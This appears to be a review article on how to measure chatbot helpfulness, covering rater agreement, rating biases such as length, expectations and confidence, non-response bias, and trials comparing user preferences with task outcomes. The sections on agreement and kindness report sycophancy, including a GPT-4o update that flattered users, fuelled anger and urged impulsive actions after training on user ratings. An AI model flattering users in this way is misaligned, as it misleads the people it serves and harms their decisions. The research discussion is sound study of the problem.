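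The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that the order in which they work doesn't matter, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites evidence that severity drifts over time, so a rater who starts out generous may later become strict. Newer versions relax some of these assumptions but need more ratings.

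Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, applied a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for every estimate. They studied 249 exchanges with CodeHelp, an AI tutor that helps students find bugs and avoids giving away solutions. Each exchange came from a different student in a large university C++ course. Two subject experts each judged every reply against a pedagogical rubric with five criteria: whether the reply recognised the student's mistake, located it, offered relevant guidance, gave accurate guidance and suggested correct next steps. The researchers counted "partial" as "no", giving 2,490 yes-or-no judgements.

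The two experts were almost equally strict, with severities of −0.036 and +0.036. A reply with a 50% chance of a "yes" from an average rater had about a 51% chance with one expert and 49% with the other. But equally strict raters can still approve different replies. The experts gave the same judgement fairly often, yet their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only low to moderate. Shin and colleagues attribute this to lopsided ratings. Each expert judged the guidance accurate in nearly nine out of ten replies, so they would agree about 80% of the time by chance alone.

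The model's estimates differed far more between criteria than between experts. For a reply of average quality to a student who had supplied too little information, the estimated chance of a "yes" was 19% for recognising the mistake, 18% for locating it, 50% for relevant guidance, 82% for accurate guidance and 81% for correct next steps. When the student had supplied enough information, the chance was about 4 percentage points higher for the first three criteria and 7 or 8 points higher for the last two, but these effects were uncertain because students had supplied too little in only 5% of the exchanges. Shin and colleagues conclude that the tutor's main weakness was diagnosing mistakes.

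The criteria fall in a different order in the raw judgements, where the experts approved about half of the replies on the two diagnosis criteria but only about 40% on relevant guidance. Differences in strictness can't explain the reversal, because the two experts were almost equally strict and both judged every reply on every criterion. The tutor did well on accuracy in both sets of figures, so that result is better supported than the finding that diagnosis was hardest.

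A Rasch analysis can also show where raters still disagree after adjusting for their severity. Cong and colleagues examined ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 language models. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. They then measured how far the ratings of each summary, on each criterion, fell from the Rasch model's predictions, which shows how hard a case was to judge. On this measure, people and language models correlated at only 0.15. A language model that roughly agrees with people about which summaries are good may therefore still be unreliable on cases that people find easy.

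### Is disagreement error or a difference in needs?

Averages and Rasch models both treat the remaining disagreement as noise. But if raters disagree because they want different things, the average may not match anyone's preferences.

Jafari and colleagues found strong evidence of such differences among experts. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to mental health questions on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. The overall ICC was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist's ratings and 0.525 for the average of all three, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the answer made the chatbot's limits clear. Alpha for that criterion was −0.203, which means they disagreed more than they would by chance.

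Interviews explained much of that result. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. An average of 3 would represent neither view. Giving each rater a single severity score wouldn't solve the problem either, because the gap between their average ratings ranged from about 0.4 points on some criteria to 1.7 on this one.

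Better measurement may be able to resolve some of this disagreement, although Jafari and colleagues argue that it cannot. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians used a structured rubric to rate the safety of chatbots in 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their reliability was 0.77. The tasks were different, so the rubric may not fully explain the agreement, but experts in this field can evidently agree when the criteria are specific enough. A rubric can also produce agreement by requiring raters to apply one side's view. A rule that every answer must mention that it comes from an AI would have ended the psychiatrists' dispute without showing which of them was right.

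Ordinary users may differ in similar ways. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 32 university students into four personality types. Each student completed four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, without being told which, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The two chatbots' averages were almost identical, at 3.87 and 3.85. But "Rationals", the analytical type, rated GPT-4 higher (4.3, against 3.7 for Claude), while "Idealists", the imaginative type, rated Claude higher (4.4, against 3.6 for GPT-4).

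These differences are large, at 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations, but each average comes from only four students. If the researchers calculated the effect sizes from one average per student, gaps this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten, and the study had four personality types in which one could appear. No student rated both chatbots, so a few generous raters in one group could also have produced the pattern. The study shows how equal averages could hide opposite preferences, but doesn't establish that personality causes them. A stronger test would have the same people rate both chatbots on several occasions, to show how much of the disagreement reflects lasting preferences and how much is error.

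Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had LLM judges compare answers to programming problems from the point of view of different invented users. The judges preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller OpenAI model on 3% of the original problems when judging for a beginner, and on 91% when judging for an advanced developer. Both verdicts could be reasonable, because GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions while the smaller model explained more. When the researchers rewrote the problems as a beginner might phrase them, GPT-5.1's share with the beginner's judges rose from 3% to 77%.

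To check the LLM judges, Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to make some of the same comparisons. Pairs of students agreed 94% of the time on the original problems (kappa 0.80) but only 40% of the time on the personalised versions (kappa −0.17). The sample included only eight personalised comparisons, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The students also found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longer answers. The study can't show that people's needs diverge once requests become personal, because both students in each pair were judging for the same invented user and their own needs should not have mattered. The low agreement fits better with the problem that third-party raters have to guess what somebody else needs.

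### Why agreement does not establish validity

Low reliability limits how valid a rating can be. In standard test theory, the correlation between a rating and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. That limit is about 0.66 for one of Cho's tutors, whose ratings have a reliability of 0.43, and about 0.91 for the average of six. Averaging more raters raises the limit on how closely ratings can predict learning, but the actual correlation could still be zero.

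Raters can agree closely and still misjudge how helpful an answer is. A mistake they all share, such as overrating long or confident replies, does not average out, and it raises the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Researchers can also increase agreement by asking raters an easier question. For example, raters who scored answers by counting words would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would reveal little about helpfulness.

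Itzhak and colleagues' LLM judges agreed with one another on 100% of the personalised comparisons but matched the human raters on only 50%. The perfect agreement arose partly because the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed. The human raters matched one another even less often, so they weren't a reliable standard either. The researchers would have needed evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether real beginners could use the code, to find out which verdicts were right. Similarly, Cho's tutors read recorded conversations, so their agreement about a reply's usefulness doesn't show whether a child who received it could solve the next problem.

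## What raises a rating besides the quality of the answer?

Errors that raters share do not average out, so researchers need to know what causes them. An influence is a bias if it changes the rating but not the quality of the answer. The clearest evidence of bias comes from experiments in which people judge the same answer, or use the same chatbot, under different conditions. The effects of length and other features of the text are harder to interpret, because a longer answer may also be better.

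### What people expect

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the description of a chatbot affects what people think of it after using it. Each of 162 online workers in the United States was given one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms.

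Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After the three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved towards the model's real ability. Some of the gap remained, even though two-thirds of the "overstated" group were using the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the "understated" group were using the strongest.

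GPT-5 scored the finished work. Each step up in the model's real ability raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description had no significant effect. But doing better work barely affected people's opinions of the model. The researchers measured how each person's impression changed over the session, on one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. When a person's work was one standard deviation better, the change in impression differed by −0.01 standard deviations on the first scale and 0.11 on the second, neither distinguishable from zero. When the model met the person's expectations better by the same amount, the differences were 0.47 and 0.50.

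These results are about overall impressions after a session, and the text may matter more when people rate single answers. The finding that quality made no difference is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-5's quality scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, and the human raters agreed with one another no better. If only 30% of the variation in the quality scores was real, the measured correlations would be about half the true ones (the square root of 0.30 is 0.55). Even doubled, the correlations with quality, −0.01 and 0.11, are well below 0.47 and 0.50. But those larger figures compare two opinions that the same person gave in one session, so a good mood could have raised both.

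The usual remedy is blinding, or hiding the chatbot's identity until after the rating. Chatbot arenas, websites where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, work this way. Blinding fails if people recognise a chatbot's style, and it is impractical when a university wants students' opinions of a tutor they already know by name. Morabito and colleagues suggest instead asking people how good they expect the chatbot to be, then comparing the ratings of people with the same expectations. If tutor X has a higher average than tutor Y, but the two tie among students with equal expectations, X's lead probably comes from its reputation.

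### The same words, presented differently

Students may also judge the same help differently if they think it comes from a person. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher wrote the replies in both. The median score for feeling connected to the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI". The median enjoyment scores were 11 and 10 out of 12. Students felt equally competent after both sessions.

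None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons, although a study of 27 students could easily miss a real effect. The difference in connection may be real, because 11 students questioned in interviews whether an AI could offer genuine connection or care. For the first ten students, the researcher playing both tutors also knew which tutor each student thought they were talking to. The researchers checked the chat logs and found no clear sign that this changed the tutoring.

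Earlier studies that Vu and colleagues review found effects in both directions. In one, people trusted the source of some feedback more when they thought it was an AI. In another, they rated a grader as more competent and trustworthy when they thought it was human. Students in a further study rated AI feedback less favourably after learning that it came from an AI, especially on how genuine it was. The label therefore probably biases ratings of a tutor's care more than ratings of a hint's clarity. Researchers comparing several AI tutors can avoid the problem by giving them all the same label.

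The way text appears on the screen can change how people judge it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes on compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. When a visitor asked a question that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, and a stored answer, which appeared almost at once. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won an average of 57% of its votes, excluding ties, when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters also judged the text less complete, and more often called it incorrect, when it appeared almost at once.

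Raters favor answers that appear gradually over answers that appear all at once. In the Bradley–Terry model, this advantage is about as large as that of a chatbot that beats another 76% of the time. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may value work they can see, or may find text easier to follow as it unfolds. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones won no more often, so taking longer did not help by itself. Showing every answer at the same pace would remove this bias, but hiding the chatbots' names doesn't.

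### Length, formatting and vocabulary

People tend to give longer answers higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in late 2023. It compared answers to the same question and allowed for which model wrote each one. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings went with 1.93 more points, and in refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. By comparison, the same increase in how closely the answer matched the question, as measured by software, went with 3.69 more points.

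People also saw the longer answers as more factual and informative. They may often have been right, because the median answer had only 57 words and a second paragraph could easily have added something useful. Length is a worse guide to quality when raters can't judge the extra content. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones but tended to score lower on the criteria that mattered most for safety.

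Researchers can adjust a ranking for length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *g* × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer).

A computer estimates *g*, the effect of length, together with the chatbots' strengths. If chatbots A and B are equally strong, A's answers are two standard deviations longer, and *g* is 0.08, A will win about 54% of the votes. Without the term for length, A's extra wins would raise its estimated strength. Researchers can add similar terms for bold text, lists or any other feature they can count.

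*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied this method to French-language votes on compar:IA. With all measures included, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, in vocabulary variety by 17%, and in length by 8%. These effects are small, since 17% higher odds turn an even contest into a 54% chance of winning. They are also hard to separate because long answers usually contain more bold text. The estimate for bold text was 20% before the study accounted for length and language.

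Together, the adjustments moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. However, the adjusted rankings did not match outside tests of ability any better than the original ones. If some answers are long because they are thorough, adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for being thorough. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings, so readers can see which positions depend on style.

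Experiments that change the length of answers have a similar problem, because shortening a good answer may remove the part that made it good. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers took pairs of answers that 12 people had already seen and made the longer answer in each pair the shorter one. The same people then made 300 judgements on the changed pairs. The researchers warn that the results can't separate a bias towards length from real differences in quality.

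### Confidence and hidden errors

A confident tone can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. One group of online workers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and a second group marked their errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves and found that the second group had missed factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. That group also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the cautious answers contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

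Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this could be partly because good answers sound more confident. The study also showed that workers' general impression of an answer can affect their judgement of its accuracy, even when they rate accuracy separately. When the researchers paired a question with an answer to a different one, workers marked the answer as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the question.

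Some errors are hard for users to spot, whatever the tone of the answer. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot advice for people whose partners use technology to track, harass or control them. Expert reviewers found 81% of the answers from four chatbots ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. For example, GPT-4o sometimes told people worried about spyware on their phones to use a VPN, which hides internet traffic from others on a network but does not remove spyware. The researchers then asked 114 survivors of such abuse how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts had called perfect and flawed ones.

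The survivors were not rating helpfulness, and a person can reasonably feel confident about following bad advice if the steps are easy. Only 22 of the answers were "perfect", and the survivors agreed poorly with one another, so the study may have missed a real difference. The survivors also noticed some of the dangers the experts had identified, and the fear that following the advice would provoke the abuser came up 72 times in their comments. A survivor knows better than an expert whether getting a separate phone plan would start an argument, but may not know that some spyware can survive a factory reset.

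People may also lower their ratings based on how obvious a mistake is rather than how serious it is. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), some participants solved maths problems alongside two AI "peers" designed to make mistakes. "Alice" got the concepts right but made arithmetic slips, while "Charlie" calculated correctly but got the concepts wrong. Participants rated Alice lower than Charlie on nearly every quality they were asked about, including competence, helpfulness and trustworthiness.

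One problem was to find the average speed of a round trip at 30 mph one way and 50 mph back. A chatbot that averages the two speeds gets 40 mph, which looks sensible. The right answer is 37.5 mph, because the slower half of the trip takes longer. A student has to understand the problem to catch the averaging mistake, but needs only a calculator to catch a slip in the final division. Kumar and colleagues suggest that arithmetic slips got lower ratings because they are easier to see, though they did not test this. Each peer also kept the same name throughout, so participants' reactions to "Alice" and "Charlie" may have contributed to the difference in ratings.

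The remedy for hidden errors is to have someone with the necessary knowledge mark them before raters see the answer. Raters can then decide how much each mistake matters without having to find it. This takes time and money, and it changes what the ratings measure, because ordinary users see answers without marks. Ratings of marked answers are better for choosing which chatbot to recommend, but they are worse than ratings of unmarked answers at predicting which one people will like.

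### Agreement and kindness

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied its effect on people who asked a chatbot about conflicts with others. Sycophantic answers raised people's ratings of the answer's quality by an estimated 0.38 points and their willingness to return to the chatbot by 0.51, even though the same answers made them more convinced that they were in the right (by 1.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53). Agreement is not always a fault, since the user may be right.

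If a company trains a chatbot on such ratings, it may teach the chatbot to flatter. This seems to have happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the rewards it used in training. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before its release, the results of the company's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users, and began withdrawing it within days.

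OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs data and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so ratings may not have been the main cause. But ratings clearly failed as a safeguard, because users' approval was part of both training and the final test. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and could block a release over testers' doubts, even when users reacted well.

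Researchers can test whether people rate pleasing answers above accurate ones by including questions in which the user is wrong. For example, when a student insists that a faulty proof is correct, they can compare the ratings of an answer that agrees with the student and one that points out the error.

A reply can also offer kindness in place of help, which Ariel and Laban (2026) call goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. One of their examples is a person who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear, then tells the person to file for unemployment benefits today, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance. A reply that shows goal displacement tells them to take time to process the news and lean on friends, and leaves out the practical steps or buries them.

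To measure goal displacement, Ariel and Laban use a "deletion test". A rater mentally removes every sentence that offers only support, then judges whether what remains is a complete reply. They applied the test to 4,134 answers from 18 models. In scenarios where a practical obstacle stood in the way of the user's goal, the rate of goal displacement ranged from 0% for the best model to 37.7% for the worst. Goal displacement differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot can praise a bad plan and still explain every step, or offer comfort without flattery.

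Users did not rate the benchmark's answers, so it doesn't show that people give high ratings to kind but empty ones. Models that did better in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, displaced users' goals less often (a correlation of −0.71 across 15 models). More capable models may be better at both, but the result is evidence against the idea that voters generally reward empty kindness. The risk of rewarding it is probably greater when a questionnaire asks how supportive the chatbot was. Raters can use the deletion test to address this risk if they know what the user wanted. When someone wants only comfort, the mistake is to give unrequested advice, which one model did in 41.9% of such cases.

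### Who answers

Most chatbots make ratings optional, and few people give them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, users gave a thumbs up or down in about 2% of conversations. A low response rate skews the ratings only if the people who respond have different opinions from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias.

Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are not. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users click a rating button, the chatbot receives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Its approval rate appears to be 44%, although 80% of its users are satisfied. A million users who behaved the same way would also produce 44%, and the larger sample would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

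According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), both satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral users. This response bias could make opinion look more divided than it is while leaving the average about right.

One correction is to reweight the ratings by topic, as in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). Suppose that 90% of conversations are about code and 10% are about essays, and that users approve of 90% of the code answers and 50% of the essay answers. The true approval rate is 86%. If half of the ratings come from essay writers, the raw rate will be 70%. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, rather than its share of the ratings, restores the 86%. But this works only if, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate their answers. If unhappy essay writers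 leave ratings more often than happy ones, the corrected figure will still be too low.

Researchers can also compare the people who responded with those who didn't. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), a study of oral exams run by an AI, the two groups had similar final grades. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups may still have differed in how stressful they found the exam. Few researchers in education discuss non-response bias. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of 421 studies that used software to analyse students' evaluations of teaching, found a discussion of it in only 22.

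A better approach is to request ratings from a random sample of users, perhaps after one conversation in 50, and to follow up with those who don't reply. Requests annoy some people, so not everyone will reply, but a high response rate limits how wrong the result can be. Suppose 80% of respondents approve of a chatbot. With a response rate of 38%, as in the course that Niousha and colleagues studied, approval in the whole sample could be anywhere from 30% to 92%, depending on what the others think. With a response rate of 90%, it must be between 72% and 82%.

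## Do people do better at a task with the answers they prefer?

A rating is an opinion, even when the rater ignores length, tone and reputation. Researchers can test whether an answer helps by having people use it and measuring how well they do. Only a few studies have collected both opinions and results. In some, people did better with the AI they rated higher. In others, people couldn't tell which of two answers would help them more, or believed that an AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

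### How to measure a task outcome

Task-based studies randomly assign each person a particular chatbot or no AI help. If students chose their own chatbots, the strongest students might all choose chatbot X, and their good results would partly reflect their own ability. Researchers record whether each person succeeded, how long they took and what errors they made.

Researchers can also randomly choose which tasks each person does with AI and which they do without it. This removes most of the effect of differences in ability between people. But one person can't do the same task both ways, because they would remember the answer the second time.

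It also helps to define the tasks before random assignment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that an AI tool can increase the amount of code programmers write without making them more productive, because they may write wordier code or split one task into several. If researchers list the tasks first and then time each one, splitting a task doesn't make programmers look more productive.

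The main drawback of measuring outcomes is that it takes more time and money than collecting helpfulness ratings, which take a few seconds each. A study needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 80%. Becker and colleagues paid professional programmers $150 an hour for 246 tasks of about two hours each, or roughly $74,000 in total.

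The method works best for tasks whose results researchers can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that must pass a test. It works less well for essays and personal advice, where people disagree about what counts as success or the results take years to appear. For students, the outcome that matters is usually learning, which has to be measured with a test they take without the chatbot.

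### Choosing between two plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people prefer the answers that help them most. They collected 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions, all of which took several steps to solve. For each question, language models wrote two plans, which were lists of steps that guided the user towards the answer without revealing it.

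The researchers recruited 126 people. For two-thirds of them, each question went as follows:

1. The participant read both plans and chose the one that they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie.
2. The website gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had chosen, and showed it one step at a time.
3. The participant followed the plan, using a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, with a limit of 180 seconds.
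4. The website recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took.

The other participants skipped the comparison. The study cost $4,000 and produced 4,388 attempts and 5,584 comparisons.

A simple average of the results could mislead, because one plan might happen to go to better problem-solvers. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a family of methods that includes the Rasch model, to account for each person's skill. They counted a plan as more helpful if people of equal skill answered more accurately and faster with it. They considered time only for correct answers, because a quick wrong answer doesn't show that a plan is good.

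They then checked how often different ways of choosing a plan picked the more helpful one. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

| Way of choosing between two plans | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success when following each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

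Users' preferences predicted which plans helped them only slightly better than chance, and no other predictor reached 63% accuracy. The reward models matched users' preferences more often than they picked the plans that helped users, especially in trivia.

Simple features of the text explained some of the preferences. Users preferred plans with fewer, shorter steps, perhaps because they expected to have to follow the plan, whereas other studies have found that people prefer long answers. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Together with measures of vocabulary and readability, these features accounted for 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences but at most 5% of the variation in helpfulness. However, shorter trivia plans did help people more.

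On one maths problem, most users preferred the plan that worked less well. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and each game she makes four free throws (one point each) and five two-point shots. The task is to find how many three-point shots she makes per game. The preferred plan uses totals for all 15 games. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots from 345, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point shots, or three per game. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10, which leaves 9 points, or three three-point shots.

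Both plans are correct, but only 30% of people who followed the preferred plan got the right answer on their first try, while everyone who followed the other plan did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the more familiar method. The less preferred plan keeps the numbers small, an advantage that may be easier to see after trying it.

A plan can be correct without being helpful. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, and most failed because the person or the GPT-4o agent made mistakes while carrying out correct steps. An expert who only checked the plans for errors would have missed this problem.

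### How much the plans study can show

The results for users' preferences are imprecise because they come from only 150 questions of each kind. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be about 44% to 60% for maths and 48% to 64% for trivia.

The label "more helpful" is also uncertain, because each plan had only about seven attempts. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time with plan A and 70% with plan B. If seven people try each plan, A will have more successes 55% of the time, the two will tie 22% of the time, and B will have more 22% of the time. If researchers broke ties at random, they would correctly label A as more helpful only about 66% of the time.

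If every pair of plans were like this one, users who always preferred the better plan would appear to be right only 66% of the time. Measured scores of 52.0% and 55.7% would then correspond to true scores of about 56% and 67%. The actual labels may be more accurate than in this example, because the researchers also used time and allowed for skill. But label errors must cause some of the apparent failure of preferences and of every other method in the table. Noise also makes it harder to predict helpfulness from features such as length.

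Balepur and colleagues fitted their statistical model five times and got the same labels each time. This shows that the calculation was stable, but not that another group of users would have produced the same labels.

A second test in the study does not use the labels. The website assigned plans at random, so some people received the plan they had chosen and others received the one they had rejected. The two groups differed little in accuracy or speed. This comparison combines attempts from many questions, so having only seven attempts per plan affects it much less. The result also counts against the idea that people know what works for them personally, even if the majority is wrong about what works for everyone.

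The second test may still have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. It also can't distinguish whether people chose badly or the plans were about equally good. The researchers found clear differences between the better and worse plans in each pair, but they used the same results to decide which plan was better. If two plans both had a true success rate of 75%, their measured rates after seven attempts each would differ by about 18 percentage points on average, just by chance.

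Another limitation is that people stated their preferences before using the plans. Some problems appear only when someone uses a plan. For one question about a cricket team, for example, the preferred plan led a user to a search that returned an irrelevant page. A rating given afterwards could reflect such problems. The study is therefore better evidence about third-party ratings, which people usually give without acting on the answer, than about user ratings.

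People may also misjudge their own preferences before they use a system. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people comfortable with AI made choices that only weakly matched their stated preferences (correlation 0.11). The choices of people uncomfortable with AI tended to contradict their stated preferences (correlation −0.55).

### Programmers' opinions and their speed

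In programming, researchers can compare people's opinions of an AI after using it with their performance, because they can check whether code works and time how long it takes to write. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models, which either answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as the person typed. Afterwards, participants rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

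People without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on each task. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model, except GPT-4o, which had only a chat version.

| Model | Change in time per task | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds less | 6.9 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 4.2 |

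Users rated the GPT models highest, and those models also saved them time. But they rated CodeLlama-34b lowest, below a smaller model that saved no time. Many users said that CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models in the original experiment. These problems may explain its low ratings.

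The evidence that preference and performance conflict is only moderate. Of the time savings in the table, only GPT-3.5's was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. The clearest result is that people using the chat version of CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than people using the chat version of CodeLlama-7b (plausible range 3% to 39%). GPT-4o's results are harder to compare because the researchers added it later, without random assignment, and because users generally rated chat more highly than autocomplete.

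Mozannar and colleagues also found that users accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7b's. But the suggestions they accepted from the larger model were more likely to remain in their code a minute later. Keeping a suggestion may be a better sign of its value than accepting it, since people often accept code just to look at it.

The best-known evidence of a gap between opinion and outcome comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real jobs on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each job. When tools were allowed, developers could use them as much or as little as they liked.

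Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time for a job by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. For a job that would take an hour without AI, the developers believed they took about 48 minutes with it, but the measured time was about 71 minutes.

The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they had some ability to estimate time. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. This may be harder to judge because a developer who does a job with AI never sees how long the same job would have taken without it. An estimate of time saved is not a helpfulness rating, but a developer who believes that a tool saves a fifth of their time will probably call it helpful.

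The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, although neither result was clearly different from zero. These estimates probably understate the time saved, because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial couldn't show how much.

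Later estimates are much higher. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code written at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. These estimates don't show whether people have become better at judging their gains. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared the gains people reported with the gains measured for the same people.

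### Trials in which opinions and outcomes agreed

Ratings sometimes identify the AI that works better. In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, chosen at random. The assistants were an ordinary language model, the same model instructed to ask more questions, and a version trained to account for how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation. Users rated the third assistant highest. They also finished 10.4% faster with it than with the ordinary model and 15.6% faster than with the one instructed to ask questions.

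Someone who chose an assistant by its ratings would therefore also have chosen the fastest one. But the users judged the quality of their own documents, so the trial doesn't show that the writing was better. Tests with a simulated user provide some separate evidence. In those tests, the best trained version solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems, compared with 11.0% for the ordinary model.

Participants' opinions also matched their results in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), where they extracted information from clinical trial plans. They were faster and more accurate with AI, and most called it helpful and preferred it to working by hand. Ratings can match results more easily here than when people choose between two similar assistants, because the AI removed a lot of tedious work and people could notice the difference.

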